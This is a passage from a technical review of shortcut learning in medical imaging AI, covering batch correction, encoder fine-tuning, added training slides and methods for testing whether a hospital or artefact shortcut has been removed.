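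Because the software treats each image separately, the result does not depend on how cancers are spread across hospitals. However, the method assumes that overall colour is unrelated to disease. Tumours are often crowded with nuclei, which take up haematoxylin, so a slide can be dark because of the cancer rather than the laboratory. Software that scales every image to the same average darkness would remove part of this difference between cancerous and healthy tissue. The method also does not correct differences other than colour, such as those in scanner sharpness.

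### How ComBat can erase a disease

Batch correction works on the latent representation instead. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where researchers needed to merge measurements made in different batches. *Consensus in the Parliament of AI* (2025), which applies it to CT scans, gives the model for one number *y* in the representation of image *j* from hospital *i*:

*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β*X*ᵢⱼ + γᵢ + δᵢεᵢⱼ

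Here α is the overall average and β*X* is the effect of known biological variables, such as the diagnosis. The hospital shifts the number by γᵢ and scales the remaining variation ε by δᵢ. ComBat estimates both effects for each hospital and then removes them. It pools information across many numbers to make the estimates more stable.

ComBat can estimate the shift wrongly. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 patients, and 90 of A's patients have cancer but only 10 of B's do. Cancer adds 2 to one number in the representation, and hospital A's staining adds 1. The average is then 2.8 at A and 0.2 at B. If ComBat isn't given the diagnoses, it attributes the whole difference of 2.6 to the hospital and moves both averages to 1.5.

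| Group | Patients | Original value | ComBat without diagnoses | ComBat with diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 90 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 10 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cancer, hospital B | 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 90 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Nine in ten patients now have a value of 1.7 if they have cancer or 1.3 if they don't. The true effect of cancer is 2, but this gap is only 0.4, which is easily lost in the ordinary variation between patients. ComBat has also created a new hospital effect in the opposite direction, so healthy patients now score higher at B than at A.

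Plain ComBat therefore assumes that each hospital has the same mix of diagnoses. Parikh and colleagues described the same difficulty with hiding demographic information. In this example, giving ComBat the diagnoses solves the problem, because it can then compare cancers with cancers and find the correct shift of 1. But if every cancer came from A and every healthy patient from B, plain ComBat would give all of them the same value. Knowing the diagnoses would not help, because no algorithm can separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the disease when the two are perfectly linked.

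*Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) makes the same argument about single-cell data. It adds that if a batch really affects cell types differently, researchers should leave the batches unmerged rather than fit a more flexible correction.

### ComBat as hospital and diagnosis overlap

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested ComBat on whole slides while steadily strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis. They used four datasets of skin, breast and lung tissue, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. They measured the link with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when hospital and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. With equal numbers of slides from each diagnosis and each hospital, *V* = 0.5 means that 75% of one diagnosis comes from hospital A and 75% of the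 other from hospital B.

The researchers trained classifiers at five values of *V* from 0 to 1, keeping the number of slides fixed. The test slides always had *V* = 0, so recognizing the hospital would not help a classifier. Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against *V*, which is the average balanced accuracy over the range.

Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. Across six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches into a slide, ComBat lowered the summary score in 34 of 48 cases and raised it in 14. The average change was −0.63 percentage points.

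That average doesn't show how ComBat's effect differed between datasets. On Camelyon slides, ComBat helped in nine of 12 cases, once by 7.8 points. On the breast cancer slides from TCGA, a large US collection, it hurt in 11 of 12, once by 8.5 points. A likely reason for the losses is that ComBat erased disease signal, but the summary score can't confirm this because it combines slides with no link and slides with a perfect one. Comparing ComBat's effect at *V* = 0 and *V* = 0.75, with and without the diagnoses as an input, would test this explanation.

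The choice of foundation model affected scores much more than ComBat did. With the simpler way of combining patches, average scores without ComBat ranged from 67.3 for Kaiko's model to 85.0 for CONCH, which learned from images paired with text. KEEP, the other model trained with text, came second at 76.5. Virchow2, which led on de Jong and colleagues' index, scored 72.2. A team that can choose its foundation model would probably gain more from that choice than from ComBat.

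Kömen and colleagues report better results from corrections after training, which considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte's summary of the work, performance still dropped even with stain normalisation and batch correction combined. The two studies do not directly conflict, because they tested different tasks and Carretero and colleagues deliberately left out stain normalisation.

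### Fine-tuning the encoder

A third approach changes the foundation model itself. Developers train it on pairs of images of the same tissue, with different staining or from different scanners, and penalise it for representing the two differently. Both images share a diagnosis, so the penalty doesn't push the model to discard disease signal, even if all the cancer slides come from one hospital. ComBat and the dependence penalties that Müller and Berens tested on chest X-rays lack this protection. The approach requires pairs that differ in the same ways as slides from different hospitals.

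*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) applied one fine-tuning recipe to ten foundation models. The PathoROB index rose for all ten, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87.

| Model | Average index before | Average index after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.862 | 0.926 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
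| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |

None of the five Camelyon hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar laboratories. Before fine-tuning, when an algorithm grouped similar Phikon-v2 representations into clusters, the clusters' agreement with hospital was 0.46 and their agreement with the presence of cancer was 0.00, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, agreement was 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for cancer.

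Filiot and colleagues report a 43% gain in performance on three other benchmarks, but they calculated it from the models' rankings, which magnify small differences. The underlying scores rose much less. The average on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Still, both measures improved, whereas most interventions in the earlier sections reduced accuracy on ordinary data.

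Their claim of no trade-off holds for most models but not for every measure. For example, the score of a simple classifier on UNI2-h's representation fell from 86.3 to 85.5. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found a similar pattern with its own method. The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, with scores approaching 0.9, but for every model, slightly fewer of each patch's neighbours on TCGA shared its tissue class.

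The index describes how a representation is arranged, so a higher value does not by itself mean better diagnoses. Grisi and colleagues offer some evidence that the two are connected, since models with higher margins in their tests lost less accuracy when a classifier could learn a hospital shortcut. The obvious next experiment would be to run the fine-tuned models through Carretero and colleagues' test with *V* close to 1.

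In a lighter version of this idea, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, train only a small add-on to the model, using strongly altered images, and find fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the result. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) is more radical and replaces each image's representation with that of a text description. A language model writes the description, with instructions to cover the cells and tissue architecture and leave out colour and brightness. As with KnoBo's medical questions, information about the hospital can still remain if differences between hospitals affect how the language model interprets the image.

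### An invariance objective for oral cancer

Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, built a similar requirement into the training of a diagnostic classifier. They show the network two randomly recoloured copies of each image and add a loss that is essentially

2 − 2 cos(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the copies' representations. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.2 if their cosine is 0.9. A second term penalises different predictions for the two copies. A third compares hospitals, but only within a diagnosis:

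(1/*d*) ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + (1/4*d*²) ‖Σ_A − Σ_B‖²

Here *d* is the length of the representation, μ_A is the average representation of one class from hospital A, such as the cancers, and Σ_A describes how those representations vary. Matching cancers with cancers avoids plain ComBat's mistake. During training, the method also mixes the average and spread of the network's internal signals between images, on the theory that these statistics mostly reflect style.

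Their images came from two Indian institutions, with no record of which patient each belonged to. They divided the images into five "virtual hospitals" and gave each group its own colouring, such as pale or rich in eosin. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. AUROC was 0.894 with ordinary training, 0.906 with the new objective and 0.865 with a standard form of stain normalisation. The gain over ordinary training is uncertain. With the five virtual hospitals as the units of analysis, it was 0.5 points (95% interval −1.5 to 2.5).

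Switching to a frozen pathology foundation model raised the scores, and adding the objective against using colour raised AUROC further, from 0.923 to 0.934 on the same representations. A better encoder and this objective can therefore complement each other.

Hua and Zhou then tested their trained models on 150 patients from other institutions, and every method fell to chance. They attribute the failure mainly to scale, since the new images had a different magnification and showed a different amount of tissue. Training on recoloured copies had prepared the networks only for changes in colour. In an earlier test, models trained on one magnification and tested on another had also done poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.616 with ordinary training and 0.657 with Hua and Zhou's objective.

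The virtual hospitals also had almost identical shares of cancer, so a network could not use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The experiment measures how well a network performs on unfamiliar colours, which is a different problem from a learned link between colour and diagnosis. An invariance objective could help with both, but only a test like Carretero and colleagues' would show whether it removes the learned link.

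### Adding slides from elsewhere

Chai and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, including some outside slides in training. They trained classifiers to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, including sarcomas and benign growths that resemble them. The first training set was 835 slides stained and scanned at one London hospital. They tested the classifiers on 280 other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. Then they added 121 slides from the same collection to the training set and repeated the test.

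The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the 14 diagnoses, before adding the 121 slides. The last column shows whether adding them significantly improved overall accuracy on the outside slides.

| Model | Home hospital | Outside slides | Loss, in points | Significant gain from 121 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 | No |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 | No |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 | No |
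| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 | Yes |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 | Yes |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 | Yes |

Only the models that had lost the most showed clear gains. For the top three models, any gain was too small to establish. The statistical test also treated the before and after predictions as if they came from different slides, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

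The remedy took only 121 slides, about nine per diagnosis and fewer than two per institution, so the classifiers can't have learned each laboratory's staining separately. More likely, they learned that staining varies. Part of the gain could come from having 14% more training slides, and Chai and colleagues did not test this by adding 121 slides from the home hospital instead. But three of the models did slightly worse at the home hospital after the addition, which suggests that the variety mattered more than the number.

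All the original training slides came from one hospital, so here too the signature could not have predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers lost accuracy because the outside slides looked unfamiliar. If the training data do contain a hospital shortcut, adding a few slides may not remove it, and a careless selection could create a new one. For example, if a hospital contributes 50 slides and all of them show cancer, the classifier can learn that this hospital's tint means cancer. Compton and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they added a second hospital's chest X-rays. The new slides should cover every diagnosis in proportions close to those in the existing data, or the training should reweight them.

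Chai and colleagues did not test ComBat or a fine-tuned encoder on the sarcoma slides, so there is no direct comparison between removing the hospital's signature and adding outside slides for variety. A fine-tuned encoder needs no labels from the new hospital, and Filiot and colleagues have released two, but a developer who adopts one must refit and revalidate every classifier built on the old encoder. Outside slides need a pathologist's diagnosis, which is expensive for rare tumours.

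Local slides can also correct for differences that nobody thought to remove, such as the difference in magnification that made Hua and Zhou's networks fail. A hospital can also set some aside to measure the classifier's accuracy before using it. Even 60 slides would give a useful but imprecise estimate. If the classifier got 90% right, the 95% interval would run from roughly 82% to 98%.

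## What different tests can show about a removed shortcut

After removing a shortcut, few researchers measure the classifier's accuracy on patients from a new hospital. Most test something narrower, such as whether the model still responds to a timestamp. The table lists the main experiments in the eight cases so far.

| Case | What the researchers changed | What they had to label | Test and main result | Unseen hospital? |
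|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | One term of an additive model | Nothing new; asthma was in the records | Clinical judgement; no test isolates the benefit | No |
| Rulers and dark corners | Final layers, with a penalty on unwanted concepts | 70 images with and 70 without each concept | Test images without the planted artefact: accuracy 61% → 83% for dark corners, 78% → 80% for rulers | Separate collection, for skin tone only |
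| Artefacts in four datasets | A direction in the representation | Which images contain the artefact | Artefact in every test image: endoscopy accuracy 62% → 96% | No |
| Concepts from medical articles | What the final layer can use | Medical concepts, which language models labelled | Reversed test sets: X-ray accuracy 17% → 59% | No |
| Chest drains | Output scores | Drain status of validation films and of every new patient | Films that contradict the shortcut: AUROC 0.23 → 0.73 | No |
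| Sex and pleural effusion | Sampling of films and layout of the representation | Sex of every training patient | Reversed test set: AUROC 0.46 → 0.85; leakage 85% → 54% | No |
| Race, sex and age | Sampling, loss or adversarial training | Race, sex and age of training patients | Fairness gaps: home results a reasonable guide in 8 of 16 combinations | Yes |
| Tissue slides | The representation, or the mix of training slides | Hospital of each slide, or matched pairs of images | Fine-tuned encoders: robustness index 0.72 → 0.87 | Yes |

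The last two rows involve unseen hospitals, but neither main result is a gain in diagnostic accuracy there.

### COVID-19 radiographs inside and outside the training hospitals

Early in the pandemic, external testing exposed a serious problem with networks trained to detect COVID-19 in radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as several teams that had reported excellent results.

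The first training set combined 408 radiographs from a public COVID-19 collection, gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 NIH radiographs from patients without the disease. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. For the second, the researchers took radiographs of patients with and without the disease from the same region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts.

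DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new films from its own sources and on films from the other set. On the other set's films, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second.

The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not reduce it. It also persisted when they counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which made the labels in the two sets more alike.

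Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some films, but also the left and right markers, the image corners and the shoulders. To test whether the markers affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted probability for the patient without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, although that is still a large change in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never changed the output as much.

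DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Suppose 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 40% of the others are men, both at the training hospital and at a new one. A network that recognises only sex would have an AUROC of 0.60 at both, so its performance would look stable even though it had learned nothing about the lungs. The concern is realistic because networks trained on one dataset to recognise sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, had AUROCs of at least 0.949 on the other.

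The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the study's other findings. The networks lost about half of their performance at other hospitals, and shortcuts shared between hospitals could explain some of what remained, but the researchers did not measure how much.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two COVID-19 networks whose training data differed in quality. The first, trained on the public COVIDx collection, had an AUROC of 1.00 in-house but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The second was trained on films from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months. It scored 0.78 in-house and 0.75 to 0.79 outside, so comparing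 only the in-house scores would have favored the network that did worse on outside data.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to check the data before training a diagnostic model. They split 46,894 normal films at random, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. That network could not have learned anything about COVID-19, yet its scores separated the two classes in COVIDx with an AUROC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. In the three outside collections, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The method needs no shortcut labels, but it only detects properties that somebody already suspects.

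A good result at an outside hospital shows that a corrected model works on that hospital's patients, but not that the correction was the reason or that the shortcut is gone. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model with its uncorrected version and examine results separately for patients with and without the shortcut.

That comparison needs labels that few hospitals have. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses drain labels made by hand for 3,709 NIH films, all from patients with pneumothorax, and labels from a neural network for the rest. Cases can also be scarce. One of the paper's validation sets, from a Spanish hospital, has 17,194 films, of which only 53 show pneumothorax.

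*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used an AI coding agent to build a drain detector from the same hand-made labels. The detector found every drain in the held-out films and was 97.1% accurate. If all those films showed pneumothorax, these figures do not measure how well it works on patients without the condition. The researchers then used the detector to label films from other hospitals, and they acknowledge that its labels may contain errors.

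### Adding an artefact or hiding the disease

When researchers add a ruler to an image and change nothing else, any change in the prediction must come from the edit. An unchanged prediction shows that the model ignores that ruler in that position. The test requires a convincing copy of the artefact but no new labels. Swapping random patches controls for the effect of editing.

A model that gives every image the same diagnosis, as one network apparently did after plain projection, would pass the pasted-ruler test despite being useless. Researchers therefore also need to report accuracy on ordinary images. A model that passes may still use another shortcut, or respond to real rulers that look different from the pasted one.

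Image generators can alter an X-ray to test how a classifier responds to patient characteristics such as age and sex, which can't be pasted onto the image. To test classifiers that detect pleural effusion, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) generates 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The result depends on whether the generator leaves the signs of disease unchanged.

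Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, instead hid the relevant anatomy, covering the lungs with rectangles in 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested on the masked images had AUROCs of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. Simple models that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 to 0.77. A radiology resident reading masked images found only two of 35 conditions.

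That experiment shows the films contain predictive signals outside the lungs, but not that an ordinary network uses them. So the researchers also tested networks trained on whole films, which did better on films without the lungs than on films with only the lungs for all five conditions. Some signals outside the lungs are medically valid, since the heart stays visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs, and fluid can collect at the edge. The masked films also looked unlike the training films, which could have affected results on the two masked versions differently.

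The signals outside the lungs transferred poorly. Networks trained with the rectangles had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on whole NIH films, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole films. In this case, an external test would have revealed a model's reliance on these signals.

### Looking in the right place for the wrong reason

Sourget and colleagues also tested networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. AUROC was close to chance when the disc was hidden (0.58 with a close-fitting mask and 0.44 with a rectangular one) and 0.78 when only the disc was visible. By this test, the networks seemed to rely on the right anatomy.

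In a further experiment, however, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in images of one class only, and AUROC rose to 1.0 for the network trained on the disc alone. This suggested that the network could use the disc's size to tell the classes apart. Size alone is not a sign of glaucoma; doctors look at the proportions inside the disc. A heatmap that highlighted the disc would have looked reassuring but could not have shown which property of the disc the network was using.

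Heatmaps can reveal a visible shortcut, such as a pacemaker, more easily than they can rule one out. They don't require shortcut labels, but a person has to interpret them. They are poorly suited to finding scanner noise, which is spread over the whole image.

Concept sensitivity is more specific, but it requires images with and without the artefact, and a score of zero does not prove that the shortcut is gone. The vision transformers tested with inserted artefacts scored zero and still made almost as many errors as before.

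Similarity between representations can also mislead. In the glaucoma networks, representations of whole images were much closer to those of images without the disc (a cosine similarity of 0.97) than to those of the disc alone (0.69). Yet the networks could hardly diagnose glaucoma without the disc. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the first two representations are similar because the images share most of their pixels.

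### Reversing the link

A reversed test set measures accuracy on images where the shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis. If a model is as accurate on these images as on those where the shortcut points to the right one, it probably relies little on that shortcut. The test requires knowing whether the shortcut is present in every image, and having enough images where it points to the wrong diagnosis.

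A high score on the reversed set alone can be misleading, because overcorrection also raises it. Suppose a model has learned to count a chest drain as evidence against pneumothorax. This error raises its score on a reversed set, where most patients with pneumothorax have no drain and most others have one. On an ordinary ward, the model would miss treated patients and raise false alarms about people without drains. Reporting results for both kinds of film separately, as Kina and Petersen do, reveals overcorrection.

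Test images that reverse the shortcut's link to the diagnosis usually come from the same scanners and hospitals as the training data, so a model can pass this test and still fail on unfamiliar equipment. The model may also rely on another shortcut that the researchers did not reverse.

### Probing for leakage

A probe, a small classifier used to test for leakage, can miss information that another kind of classifier would find, and can find information that the model does not use. Leakage and accuracy tests disagreed in the chest X-ray comparison by Müller and Berens, but they sometimes agree. For example, when Fay and colleagues linked effusion to both sex and age, the methods that scored near 50% on the reversed set also left confounders predictable with more than 60% accuracy.

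In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) try to make such audits more reliable by combining detectors. Their free toolkit contains more than 20 detectors, and they compared 13 that need only representations and labels. These include probes and methods that look for clusters or for differences in error rates between groups. The toolkit can run the same detectors again after an intervention.

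Three of the 13 detectors reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. Requiring agreement from at least seven of the 12 detectors in that experiment eliminated these false alarms. However, only five detectors detected a weak planted signal, so this rule would have missed it.

On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged patient sex, and six or seven flagged race. Of the ten detectors left after excluding the three unreliable ones, three to five flagged sex and three or four flagged race. The probes found sex but not race, so an audit that used only probes would have cleared these networks on race.

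For each network, the same detectors flagged age and race, although the two attributes divide patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues take this to suggest that yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences. The toolkit can help researchers decide what to investigate, but a network may encode an attribute without using it, so it would be only weak evidence that a correction worked if fewer detectors flagged an attribute afterward.

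### Varying how much the network encodes

Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues developed, comes closer to showing whether a network uses the information it encodes. They vary how strongly a network encodes age by scaling the gradient from a second output that predicts age. They train five networks at each of 25 scaling factors, which gives them 125 networks to compare.

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an influence that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition lets them study attributes such as age, which can be a legitimate reason to suspect a disease. They measure how much each network's error rates change with patient age, then check whether the rates change more in networks that encode age more strongly. If so, age encoding is probably contributing to the unequal errors.

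In NIH films, patients with an effusion were only about three years older on average than the others, but networks that encoded age more strongly still had more unequal errors (correlation 0.22). When the researchers widened the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed the age difference, the correlation was no longer significant and the average AUROC stayed at 0.88. This is good evidence that balancing the data removed the age shortcut without a loss of accuracy. Race also acted as a shortcut in networks that detected enlarged hearts on CheXpert (correlation 0.47).

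Unequal errors can have causes other than a shortcut. In a study of a skin model, patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others, and the model's error rates differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But varying how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on this difference. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may contain too few of them. The evidence against a shortcut is not strong, since the correlation between age encoding and the difference in error rates was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-rays.

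The method uses many networks to test a training procedure, so passing it does not show that one particular finished model avoids the shortcut. It requires the attribute to be recorded for every patient, networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode it, and enough patients in each group to measure error rates. A training procedure could pass the test for age and still produce networks that rely on the scanner.

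### Estimating external accuracy without external data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to predict the external AUROC from the training hospital's data alone. They shuffle all the pixels in each image at random, which destroys anatomy but preserves the overall mix of light and dark. Then they train a new network on the shuffled images. If it can still predict the diagnosis, they assume that it is using differences in how hospitals acquire images. Their estimate is

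*P*(external) = *P*(in-house) − *P*(shuffled) + 0.5

The last term is there because a network that learns nothing from shuffled images scores 0.5, in which case the formula predicts no loss.

The researchers tested this on 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. The data included CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and written notes. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs.

| Training data | In-house | Shuffled | Estimated external | Measured external |
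|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In-house scores overestimated external performance by 0.20 on average, while the new estimates were too low by 0.04 on average. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the 0.04 figure, but the average size of the error across all 11 comparisons is still only about 0.05. The worst estimate, for the heart recordings, was 0.18 too low. The ordinary in-house score was at least as close as the new estimate in three comparisons, including one of CheXpert networks on MIMIC-CXR films (0.79 in-house, 0.77 measured externally).

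The formula assumes that any information left after shuffling an image will not help classify images from other hospitals. Networks trained on shuffled images had an average AUROC of only 0.52 on shuffled images from other hospitals, which supports this assumption. But some diseases also change the mix of light and dark, and the formula counts that information as a shortcut. The formula also misses any shortcut that depends only on shape or position, because shuffling destroys both. The position of the shoulders in the COVID-19 films might be such a shortcut.

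Applying the formula to a corrected model can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a correction removes a brightness shortcut from the MIMIC-CXR network and lowers its in-house AUROC from 0.85 to 0.78. If the shuffled network is trained as before, it still scores 0.63, so the estimate falls by 0.07, even if the corrected model does better at other hospitals. Researchers would at least have to apply the same correction to the shuffled network. Ong Ly and colleagues did not test their method on corrected models.

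### Choosing settings on data that contain the shortcut

Most interventions have an adjustable strength, such as the weight λ of a penalty. Choosing this strength on validation data that contain the shortcut can undo the intervention, and Ross and colleagues warned against doing so.

At hospital A in the worked example, the marker agrees with the label for 95% of patients, while the true finding agrees with it for 80%. With λ = 0, the model relies on the marker and is 95% accurate on validation data from A. With a large λ, it relies on the finding and is 80% accurate. A team that chooses λ by accuracy on this data will therefore pick λ = 0 and keep the model that relies on the marker.

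The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. To prevent overfitting, DeGrave and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest AUROC on validation films from the training sources. A team that selected versions this way while testing a correction could discard the ones that relied least on the shortcut.

Kina and Petersen avoid this by choosing the settings with the highest harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one on validation films that follow the shortcut and one on validation films that contradict it. The same method works with accuracy at hospital A. A model that follows the marker is right for 100% of patients whose marker agrees with the label and 0% of the rest, so its harmonic mean is zero. A model that follows the finding is right for 80% of patients in both groups, so its harmonic mean is 80%.

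Choosing an intervention's settings on validation cases that contradict the shortcut requires shortcut labels for the validation data, even if the intervention itself needs none. It also requires enough of these cases. In Kina and Petersen's CheXpert experiment, only about 144 of the 577 validation films contradicted the shortcut. A team could instead choose settings on data from a second hospital, but it would then need data from a third for a true external test.

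### Prospective use in a clinic

A prospective test follows new patients after researchers have fixed the model. None of the eight cases included one. The closest is the GAM Changer team's plan to follow an edited sepsis model at a large hospital.

A test at one hospital could begin by running the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients without showing doctors the results. This would show whether the correction helps with the hospital's current scanners and usual mix of patients. The test would need reliable diagnoses and, to explain any difference between the models, a record of which patients had the shortcut. The result might still not apply to another hospital, or to the same one after it buys a new scanner.

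Silent testing would not show whether the correction improves care in the asthma case, where the unedited model would probably still predict deaths better. To learn that about any correction, researchers would have to show doctors the predictions and compare patient outcomes, for example by randomly assigning wards to one model or the other. With asthma, they would also need safeguards to keep doctors from withholding treatment because of a falsely low risk prediction.

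Rare conditions make prospective tests slow. If 2% of an emergency department's patients have pneumothorax, researchers would need about 5,000 patients to see 100 cases. If the corrected model detected 80 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 71% to 87%.
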